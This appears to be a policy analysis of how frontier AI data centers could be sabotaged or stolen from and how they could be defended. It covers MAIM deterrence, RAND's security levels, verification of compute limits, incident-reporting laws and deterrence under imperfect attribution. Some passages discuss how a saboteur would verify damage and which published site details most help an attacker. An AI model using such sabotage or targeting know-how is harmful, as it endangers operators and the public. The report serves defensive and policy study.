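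(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 14%

An attack based on this evidence would hit a harmless project about six times out of seven. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the danger and want states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. Analysts could look for customers using the new cloud service, or the government could simply ask. Arnold doubts that either country would make the distinction accurately and quickly enough.

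A false negative is a real threat that goes unnoticed. Arnold imagines American spies missing a powerful new model architecture in China. Suppose analysts believe a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations. A site that can perform 5.5×10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about six months, so the analysts plan to check again in three months. If the new architecture needs only a tenth as much computing, the site could finish in 18 days, before the analysts check again.

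Lowering the threshold would reduce the number of missed projects but increase false alarms, because more ordinary sites would exceed it. Better sources inside the project would reduce both kinds of error, but would require more spying. The choice of threshold also depends on which error a government fears more. A government that thinks missing a rival's breakthrough would mean permanent defeat may attack on weak evidence.

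*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers MAIM's critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That may well be true, but it doesn't solve Arnold's problem, because a frightened government that can't see clearly still has a motive for sabotage and is more likely to choose the wrong target. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to frontier AI development, also stresses the need for observable progress. Its *Refining MAIM* points out that enforcing limits by force depends on outsiders being able to detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time.

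### Knowing whether interference worked

A saboteur has to verify whether the interference caused a delay. Open destruction is fairly easy to check, as satellite images of Amazon's damaged sites in Bahrain showed. Hidden degradation, which makes a project slower or less successful without an obvious failure, may leave nothing to photograph. There is little public research on how a saboteur would confirm it.

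The main difficulty for a saboteur judging the effect from outside is knowing what would have happened otherwise. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons every few hours, and developers change their plans without announcing it. Suppose a run's completion time is normally distributed with a mean of 100 days and a standard deviation of 20, and successful sabotage would add ten days. If the saboteur starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the sabotage worked, seeing the run end on day 110 raises that chance only to 53%, and seeing it end on day 130 raises it only to 65%. In practice, an outsider seldom knows either the planned or the actual finishing date.

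A saboteur cannot conclude from a late or disappointing model that the sabotage worked, because the developer may have had a bad idea. The victim may also have discovered the interference, repaired the damage and kept quiet. To find out more, the saboteur would need a source inside the project or continued access to its systems, and both increase the risk of discovery.

After the Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, outside analysts used international inspectors' centrifuge counts to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines. The counts couldn't establish how many the malware had destroyed, because centrifuges also broke down for ordinary reasons. Outsiders have no comparable counts for AI training, so the effects of sabotage would be harder for them to see.

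This uncertainty may discourage a cautious government, which would be accepting a known risk of exposure for a benefit it can't measure. A more fearful government may try again. If each attempt carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, seven attempts carry a 52% risk of at least one discovery. The real risk probably grows faster, since the victim can compare incidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also raises the possibility that saboteurs will run out of methods as defenses improve. A government that loses confidence in covert sabotage might then turn to attacks whose damage it can see from orbit, which would be far more dangerous.

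An operator can keep a saboteur uncertain about the effects of an attack by reporting failures privately to the authorities and saying little in public about the progress of a run. Other operators would then learn less from its accidents, unless the authorities pass on the lessons without identifying the site.

### Public oversight and an attacker's needs

Public information about clusters has benefits. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although the Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an October image showed 12. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that its database is meant to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. An international agreement to limit compute would need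 even more information, because countries can't check the limit without knowing where the compute is.

Public information about computing clusters can also help an attacker choose a site. A major state probably gains little from a public database because it has its own satellites and spies, but an extremist group could gain much more. Secrecy about locations is therefore most useful against weaker attackers, though it is hard to hide a site that is as large as a small town and employs thousands of builders.

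A better compromise is to publish the details the public needs and withhold those that mainly help an attacker. Neighbors have good reason to know a site's total power, water use and emissions, but they rarely need detailed drawings. Epoch AI notes that permit applications often contain blueprints. Local governments could withhold the blueprints and still publish the emissions figures. Delaying publication can hide whether a site has recovered from damage, but it can't hide a building that has stood for years. The public doesn't need a schedule of which training job runs at which site, and that schedule is probably the most valuable information for a saboteur.

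Deterrence creates a conflict over how strong security should be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that fairly weak security could help countries see one another's progress, while stronger security is needed to stop other actors from stealing models and secrets. But an operator can't easily leave a gap that only the intended foreign government will use. Agreed monitoring is much safer because the operator knows who is watching and what they can see.

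### Ways to reveal less

| Method | What it would show | Risk if information leaks | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated reporting | Total compute or electricity use across many sites | Low for any one site | Companies could start now, but someone has to check the figures |
| On-site inspectors | The chips present and, with enough access, the work they do | High, because inspectors learn the layout and routines | The methods exist, but no international AI inspectorate does |
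| Chip-based checks | A chip's location or some facts about its work | Low if the system reveals only the agreed facts | Mostly research and early designs, with doubts about tampering |

Aggregated reporting suits public oversight because a developer could publish its total electricity use each quarter without revealing how much each site used. Governments might also find electricity data fairly easy to exchange, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it less sensitive than other intelligence. But totals can't show whether a company trained a forbidden model, and a dishonest company could leave out a site.

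Inspectors can check much more, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections. Inspectors could check whether a site has the declared number of chips and tell other governments only whether it does. The operator would have to trust the inspectors, because they would have some of an insider's access. Escorts and strict limits on what inspectors may record would reduce the risk of them misusing that access, but would also make it easier for the operator to hide something.

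Chip-based checks could eventually reveal less about a developer's work than any other kind of check, because in principle a developer could prove that it had followed the rules for a training run without handing over the model or its data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that someone could fool location checks by tampering with the chip or faking its position signal, and that current chips probably aren't secure enough. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that separate devices measuring power and network traffic might cover chips without built-in security, but they don't settle whether this would work in every case. Until these devices can cover every case, inspectors would have to watch those chips or confirm that they are switched off.

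Monitoring can also increase the physical risk. Koopmanschap and Barten favor moving all AI chips covered by an agreement into monitored facilities, partly because an operator can then cut the power to a whole facility from one point. This makes a violation easier to stop but also makes each facility a more valuable target. An agreement that concentrates compute this way should therefore set standards for protection as well as rules for inspection.

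None of the three methods finds undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding them to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous systems come to need less compute, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work when training is spread over small clusters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal clusters on the seabed, and notes that it is still unclear whether anyone could build them large enough for frontier training.

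## Security standards and legal duties

An agreement or law that requires operators to protect their clusters has to define adequate protection. The best-known scale, published by RAND in 2024, has five security levels and measures how well a developer protects its model weights from theft.

### RAND's five levels

RAND divides attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level for each group as the protection needed to stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more.

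| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Guarded data centers, visitor logs, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders | Frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices, security checks on the whole supply chain |
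| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort a state will devote to one target. RAND assumes that the leading states can carry out more than 100 SL4-level operations each year, but only a handful at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard aims for SL5, describe an SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

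To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack. The experts judged how feasible each method was for each group of attackers. RAND then generally placed each safeguard at the lowest level where attackers could realistically use the method it counters. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed judgments, and RAND says they aren't a complete standard. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

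### What a scale for theft leaves out

RAND's experts counted an attack as successful only if it helped the attacker steal model weights. By that test, an arson attack that closed a site for six months would count as a failure. RAND's list includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, but only as ways to reach the weights. This choice fits Harris and Harris's complaint about existing assessments, though RAND states it openly and acknowledges that keeping AI systems running also matters.

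Guards, staff vetting and supplier checks help against both theft and sabotage. Limits on how fast data can leave a site help only against theft, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. If a link carries one megabyte per second, a thief needs 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, which gives the operator time to notice.

Some safeguards against theft could make sabotage more damaging. At SL5, RAND rules out any backup method for recovering encryption keys, so an attacker who destroys the keys also makes the weights unusable. RAND also puts security ahead of availability. For example, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

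The draft SL5 standard creates a similar conflict over location. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that can use the weights directly, to stay inside a single facility. Large transfers out of it must travel on encrypted physical media. A 14-terabyte checkpoint that could reach a distant site in about 20 minutes over a fast link might instead take a day by courier. If an attack came during that day, the developer would lose up to a day's extra work, which is minor next to months of closure. Training one model across several sites is a much bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about exchanging results once a day on physical media, but list the question as unresolved.

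Extra security equipment can also fail. Under the draft standard, a link between facilities works only while both of its encryption devices do. If each device is out of service 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, the link's expected downtime is about 17 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single device. It is also unclear how to provide backups for devices that block all traffic when they break.

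*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a separate four-tier scale, already in place, from the Telecommunications Industry Association that rates a data center's resilience by features such as its power, cooling and redundancy. A high-tier site is well protected against ordinary breakdowns but much less against deliberate damage, so a site could reach the top of both scales and still be easy for a capable saboteur to shut down.

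Work on SL5 in 2026 has begun to address this. Thiergart and colleagues aim for availability as well as secrecy and integrity (protection from tampering). Their construction rules depend on whether an operator fears only theft or also sabotage. They haven't settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share, one of the most important questions for anyone worried about sabotage. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

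Other groups are working on related standards. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, on secure building rules for SL5, and on protecting mechanical and electrical systems from states, companies and civil threats. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the original levels to research secrets and identifies 44 methods of attack, but it also deals with disclosure rather than destruction.

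### Four assessments of the gap

IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by comparing widely used general standards with the needs of a site where one company trains frontier models. Lee proposes a security framework with six layers: hardware, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access and geopolitics. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gap would cost at least $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defenses by 2030.

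| Assessment | Method | Theft or physical sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Interviews with and input from 21 experts | Mainly theft, though it names sabotage and tampering with power and cooling equipment |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Survey of existing standards | Mainly theft and tampering with training runs, with physical attacks as one gap among several |
| Lee | Five interviews and more than 100 sources | Mainly cyberattacks and theft, with physical access as one of six layers |
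| American Security Project | Policy research with graduate students, including some interviews | Physical sabotage directly, including attacks on power and water |

The Foundation for American Innovation is right to treat tampering with a training run as a separate danger. A developer would notice a destroyed checkpoint but might keep training from an altered one. If nobody noticed the change for 30 days, the developer could lose 30 days of work even though every chip had been running. The Foundation finds that existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, and recommends strictly controlling access to the systems that store them. Keeping older copies that nobody can alter would also limit the loss.

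Two drafts began to fill the gap in 2026, the SL5 standard in March and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July. The second is NIST's draft on the computing environment, which is voluntary for private companies. Bennett Tomlinson also wrote the Foundation's analysis, so the NIST draft isn't fully independent confirmation of it, but it does show that the concern has reached NIST, the body best placed to write a US standard.

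The $2 billion estimate is poorly supported, because the American Security Project cites only a commercial guide to data center costs and doesn't explain how it used the guide to reach the total. The sum is 0.4% of the $500 billion the organization wants for additional computing. If 20 large sites shared the money equally, each would get $100 million, which is the cost of ten days of idle computing at the 750-megawatt site in the earlier example. That could buy a lot of fencing, monitoring and spare equipment, but it would cover only half the cost of the $200 million underground shelter that a bunker builder described. The estimate is plausible for basic improvements but probably far too low for protection against a determined state.

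### A data center designed around its secrets

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that puts security ahead of convenience in data centers for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The design splits the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended. The design also limits outside connections, keeps the software fixed and allows few people to enter.

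RAND says this design could meet SL5 with proven technology, though it considered that level out of reach in 2024. The positions are compatible because the new facility does much less than an ordinary data center. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges others to start detailed designs and prototypes. Until someone builds and attacks a prototype, the claim that the design can resist the most capable states will remain untested.

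In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides co-written by a RAND researcher, Comer and Young (2026) explain how a team might arrive at similar restrictions. They start with the losses an operator can't accept, remove every unnecessary step and feature, and then limit whatever remains. The facility they describe has no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and needs hardly anyone on site. It runs only intermittently, for users who can tolerate delays.

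Each restriction removes a route for sabotage as well as theft. A remote intruder has no connection to exploit, any change to fixed software is suspicious, and a small staff includes fewer potential insider threats. But someone could still shut the facility down by damaging its substation. RAND's stated aims are secrecy and integrity, and a facility that tolerates interruptions can meet both while switched off.

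These restrictions are much harder to apply to a large training cluster. Researchers often change their code, and thousands of chips must exchange results throughout the run. Hardware also needs frequent attention. Meta's Llama 3 run had about eight unexpected interruptions a day on 16,000 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would have almost 50 at the same rate per chip. Many interruptions don't need a technician, but a site with hardly any staff would leave more broken chips idle.

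Thiergart and colleagues offer a compromise for labs that still need to experiment. Chips inside the weight enclaves run only tested, digitally signed code. Researchers and AI models can try out new code in confined systems elsewhere on the network. This preserves some of the benefit of fixed software but slows changes to the main training run.

Inference is also easier to duplicate than training, because an operator can run the same finished model at several secure sites and keep answering requests if one closes. A training run that needs every chip in one cluster would stop if that cluster closed.

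### Critical status and incident reports

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure? | Part of existing sectors, without a sector of their own | Yes, since September 2024 | Providers of data center services belong to a sector of high criticality |
| Who must report incidents? | Companies covered by various data breach and cyber rules | Most larger data centers, under a bill introduced in 2025 | Providers of data center services |
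| Who may stop a hostile drone? | Certain federal agencies, and some trained state and local police | Mainly the police and armed forces | Depends on national law |

A US presidential memorandum of April 2024, known as NSM-22, lists 16 critical sectors. Data centers fall under several of them, including information technology, but have no sector of their own, so no single agency is responsible for studying their risks or leading the response to an attack. Lee writes that the memorandum designated data centers as critical, while the American Security Project says they lack a designation, but this disagreement is mostly about wording.

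The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, overseen by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The designation would achieve little without staff and money. CISA had planned to investigate how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but Bloomberg Government reports that a partial government shutdown halted the work in early 2026.

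In the US, cloud companies that host federal AI systems must meet physical security requirements, but no federal rule requires background checks for staff at other AI data centers. The grid security standard CIP-014 requires protection for some substations but not for the data centers they supply. Most operators therefore decide for themselves how well to guard their buildings.

On 29 April 2026, experts told a House Homeland Security subcommittee that the federal government should do more to prevent attacks on data centers. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery argued that the resilience of data centers deserves as much attention as the debate over building them. Bloomberg Government reported the next day that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting security requirements specific to data centers. In June, the American Security Project was still calling on Congress and the president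 to act.

US reporting rules mostly concern data and computers. More than 50 breach notification laws can apply when someone obtains personal information, and listed companies must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but in June 2026 the American Security Project described the detailed rules as still forthcoming. None of these duties clearly covers a cluster operator whose generators burn in an arson attack. Electric utilities, however, must report serious physical attacks on their own equipment to the Department of Energy.

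Without a duty to report, a company can decide for itself whether to tell the government about an incident. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone. Legal protection for companies that voluntarily share cyber threat information lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026.

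In the EU, the 2022 NIS2 directive requires providers of data center services to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Under EU rules from 2024, an incident counts as significant if someone compromises physical access to the data center, so a break-in can trigger the duty even if no data is lost. But the directive's definition of data center services excludes buildings that a company runs only for its own purposes, so these duties may not apply to a developer that trains models in its own data center, unless it also provides another service that the directive covers.

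The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice that explains this duty focuses on unauthorized access and theft, as RAND's security levels do.

The United Kingdom made data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That status brings more government support but doesn't itself impose security duties. A bill introduced in November 2025 would regulate data centers with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business. It would therefore cover a large private training cluster that the EU's definition might miss. Operators would have to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government still listed the UK among countries only considering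 new requirements.

All these duties work best when an operator recognizes an attack immediately, which staff at the Polish heating plant did not do. A better rule would follow CERT Polska's advice and require operators of the largest clusters to report long outages with no established cause. This would produce many reports of ordinary faults, but the authorities need those to estimate base rates.

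### Stopping a drone

A private operator in the United States can watch for drones but generally can't legally bring one down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting at it can be a serious crime, and jamming its radio signals is also illegal. Even a detector can cause legal trouble if it intercepts communications.

Certain federal agencies may stop drones that threaten protected sites. A December 2025 defense law extended similar powers to state and local police who have completed federal training, for use at places such as major events and critical infrastructure. A cluster operator would still need a trained team nearby, because a drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour covers five kilometers in five minutes, and the police may take longer than that to arrive.

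British companies can't lawfully jam drones either. EU countries set most of their own rules on who may stop a drone, so a company with sites in several countries needs a separate plan for each. In all these places, an operator can usually agree on a response with the police, put screens over outdoor equipment and space critical units apart without special powers.

### Who should pay

IAPS argues that companies are likely to spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. Suppose a safeguard against sabotage costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a six-month closure by two percentage points. If the closure would cost the operator $1.8 billion, the safeguard is worth $36 million a year to the operator, so the operator won't buy it. If the closure would also cost customers and the country $2 billion, the safeguard is worth $76 million a year to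 everyone combined, which is more than it costs.

This argument is stronger for theft than for sabotage. A developer whose model is stolen still has the model, while the public may suffer from what the thief does with it. In a fire, the developer loses its own computing time and equipment, so it already has a strong reason to prevent one. Competitors might gain customers. The public's share of the harm is larger if hospitals or the armed forces depend on the cluster, or if the country loses a technological lead that it values more than the company does.

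The American Security Project warns that overlapping regulations slow construction and favor large companies, which concentrates computing and creates single points of failure. A compliance program that costs $20 million a year takes up 0.1% of a $20 billion annual budget but 4% of a $500 million one. Strict rules meant to protect computing could therefore leave it in fewer hands and make each remaining site a better target.

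Delay can cost even more than compliance. If a rule held up the site in the example for 90 days, the operator would lose $900 million in computing time, equal to about 12 years of the safeguard's combined benefits. Rules can still be worthwhile, since operators can build many safeguards without delaying a site if they know the requirements early. A standard issued after most of the large sites are built would be much less useful.

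The American Security Project wants one set of federal minimum standards to replace the overlapping ones, and it would limit the new critical sector to the largest sites. It takes its threshold from a 2025 executive order, which covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. A threshold would spare small companies, but developers might build just below it.

Governments could pay for part of the protection. IAPS wants public funding for research that companies neglect, such as securing hardware supply chains, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach RAND's highest security level. Lee thinks governments should focus on incentives for operators. But subsidies might pay some of the world's richest companies for fences and spare parts they would have bought anyway.

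It is probably fairest for operators to pay for protection against criminals, extremists and ordinary insiders, as other industries do, and for governments to share the cost of defenses that matter only against a hostile state. Companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence service, and much of the benefit of resisting a foreign state goes to the public. Incident reporting can begin before funding is agreed, because it costs little and doesn't delay construction.

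## Whether threats of sabotage or retaliation deter

A government can protect clusters by helping to pay for defenses and by threatening to punish any state that attacks them. Some strategists also want governments to threaten sabotage to keep a rival from racing to build dangerous AI. Both ideas depend on how well threats work when nobody can be sure who carried out the sabotage.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

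A threat of retaliation deters an attacker if

probability of identification and punishment × cost of the punishment > gain from the attack

Suppose a rival state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 30 if punished. The threat deters it only if the probability of punishment is above one third. That is hard to achieve because punishment depends on several steps. If the victim recognizes 80% of attacks as deliberate, identifies the right state in 60% of those cases and retaliates in half of the cases it attributes correctly, the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. To deter the attack, the victim would have to raise the punishment to about 42 or become more willing to retaliate.

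It can also reduce the gain. If spare transformers and copied checkpoints halve the delay that an attack causes, the attack might be worth only 5. The required probability of punishment then falls to one sixth, or about 17%, so a 24% chance is enough.

This condition leaves out the punishment of innocent states. A state that expects to be blamed for a fire anyway has less to lose by starting one. Suppose it faces a 50% chance of punishment if it attacks and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Attacking then adds only 30 percentage points to its risk. If the punishment is worth 30, its expected punishment rises by 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is less than the gain of 10, so the state attacks. Retaliating on weak evidence therefore weakens deterrence as well as being unjust.

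### Hiding behind a more suspicious state

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) extends this reasoning to a victim with several possible attackers. In the model, at most one of them has an opportunity to attack at a time, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The victim then observes a signal, which represents everything investigators find out. It may point to an attacker or suggest that nothing unusual happened.

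If the victim's gain from punishing the guilty party is *y* and its loss from punishing an innocent one is 1 − *y*, it should retaliate against a suspect only when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is one quarter, the victim has to be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

The signal can mislead the victim in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each:

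- The victim may miss an attack. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage while the Stuxnet malware was damaging their centrifuges.
- The victim may blame the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
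- The victim may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for Michigan's Democrats.

The model's most important result is that one aggressive attacker makes the others more aggressive too. Suppose the evidence after a fire is three times as likely if state B caused it as if state A did. If both states attack equally often, there is a 75% chance that B is guilty, and a victim that needs to be 70% sure will retaliate. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same evidence gives only a 50% chance that B is guilty, and the victim won't retaliate against B. B then risks less by attacking more often, which in turn reduces the suspicion on A.

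States seem to exploit victims' readiness to blame countries they already suspect. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a believable culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack without being punished.

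Unusually many actors could be suspected of sabotaging an AI cluster, from rival states to disgruntled technicians, and accidents are also frequent. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because the victim can be surer that an apparent attack is real. When detecting an attack and identifying the attacker are independent, halving the false alarms raises the victim's suspicion of each attacker as much as doubling the share of attacks it detects. Good maintenance and steadier power prevent accidents that could be mistaken for attacks, so they help deter saboteurs, though operators pay for them for other reasons.

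### When better detection makes things worse

Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can make a victim worse at deterring them if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute.

In their example, the victim must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it fails to detect a third of each state's attacks. The attacks it detects from A all look like A's work, while those from B look like A's work half the time and B's the other half. The victim is confident enough to retaliate against whichever state an attack points to. The threat of retaliation deters each state from its less valuable attacks, so A takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and B takes 50%.

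The victim then learns to detect the attacks by A that it used to miss, but these look like B's work. If both states kept attacking at their old rates, an attack that looks like B's would have only a 38% chance of being B's, so the victim stops retaliating against B. B then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its extra attacks look like A's, which reduces the victim's confidence in A's guilt to 62%, so the victim stops retaliating against A too. Both states now attack whenever they can. If each has a one-in-three chance of getting the next opportunity, the probability of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, even though the victim now detects every attack by A.

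For an AI cluster, this is a reason to pair tamper sensors with records of who was there. It isn't a reason to avoid sensors, because an operator that finds a tampered pump can repair it, a benefit the model leaves out. The problem also disappears if better detection leaves identification unchanged, since detecting more attacks then always reduces their number.

Waiting for perfect evidence can weaken deterrence too. Suppose investigators learn that one state's attacks sometimes contain a distinctive piece of code. If they don't find the code after the next attack, they will be less sure of that state's guilt than if they had never known about it. In a numerical example with a single attacker, learning about the code raises the share of opportunities the attacker takes from a quarter to a third.

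A victim can do better by deciding on its response in advance and announcing it. But Baliga and colleagues warn against promising harsher retaliation after every kind of incident. The victim should sometimes promise less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and direct its strongest threats at the attackers that are easiest to deter, because their attacks are easy to trace or they have a lot to lose. For example, a government might promise a severe response if it traces an intrusion into a cluster's cooling controls to a foreign state, but only an investigation after an unexplained fire.

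Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a defender that can hint at its ability to retaliate but can't reliably identify attackers. In some of the outcomes they find, even imprecise hints are enough to deter an attack.

These are theoretical results, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Baliga and colleagues also assume that retaliation is worthwhile once the victim is sure enough who attacked. A government that fears escalation might do nothing even with a confession, which would make deterrence weaker than in the model.

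### What MAIM proposes

MAIM reverses the roles, because the state that threatens sabotage is trying to deter the cluster's owner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument requires four premises to be true: a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten rival states, those states could see the monopoly coming, they could sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would restrain both sides. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

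Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe responses, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on data centers and their power supply, then physical attacks and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. A state that makes its ladder clear in advance gives a rival the chance to back down before physical attacks begin.

"Superintelligence Strategy" advises governments to build large clusters far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. This would make a limited strike less likely to start a war, but also easier for a leader to order. Distance alone wouldn't protect civilians who get their power from the same substation as the cluster.

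### Would a monopoly threaten rivals?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise of peaceful use. Other states would also be in danger if that state lost control of its AI, so even an ally might want to stop the project.

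Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state would get far ahead of the others in AI. They estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in early 2025, and note that it could narrow the gap by stealing American models. A country could also protect its nuclear weapons from an AI-assisted first strike by hardening their control systems. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the United States wouldn't automatically dominate China by reaching superintelligence a week earlier, because the size of the capability gap matters more than who crosses a threshold first.

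Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. If progress gets much faster, a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability. Suppose each country's AI doubles in ability, by some measure, every eight months. A six-month lead then gives the leading country's AI 1.7 times the ability of its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month in both countries, the same lead gives it 64 times the ability.

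In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps rather than suddenly, and to reach some fields long before others. Even where AI makes discoveries quickly, people will need time to validate them and manufacture the resulting products. He also sees little sign that American or Chinese officials expect a decisive moment soon.

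Mazarr is right that a discovery isn't yet a weapon, but research might speed up more than he forecasts. He acknowledges that leaders who believe in a sudden jump may act on that belief even if they are wrong. Rivals can fear a monopoly even if one is unlikely, so the premise that they will fear one is probably MAIM's strongest.

### Could rivals see it coming?

Arnold's doubts about whether governments can observe a rival's progress are one objection to the second premise. A government with good information would still have to decide when to act. If the United States advances in many small steps, no single step may seem worth a confrontation, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem".

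Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the first to criticize MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they worry that each side would watch the other so nervously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create this danger. They propose making intelligence recursion a red line that would justify sabotage if crossed. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. They note that the United States has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

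Governments would fear each other's AI projects even without MAIM, but MAIM encourages them to act on that fear. A false alarm that might otherwise lead to more spending or spying could lead to an attack on a harmless cluster.

The power grid is also a poor comparison because everybody notices a blackout, whereas an intelligence recursion would happen inside buildings that look the same as before. Companies may not agree on when it has begun, since researchers can hand over their work to AI gradually. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that a rival must cross to reach the forbidden goal and that others can monitor. A recursion is a doubtful red line by this test unless countries agree to much closer monitoring.

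### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground. The supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and they describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research.

The RAND authors' main objection, as Mazarr summarizes it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere. The compute-destruction model described earlier supports their point, because in that model a single wave of attacks on existing clusters causes little delay.

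The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Halting one training run might take an attack on a single site, which the Harrises' study suggests could be cheap, but halting a whole country's progress takes far more. The smaller attack might be enough to interrupt a recursion if the recursion depends on a few sites and the attacking state knows which ones. But the attacker would probably have to strike again after each repair, and by then the victim would be watching for another attack.

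A race could also end before sabotage takes effect. Mazarr argues that a state with superintelligence could use it to block any attack, so a sufficiently fast developer could ignore the threat. Late sabotage is therefore much less reliable, but a state that acts early has weaker evidence that the project is dangerous.

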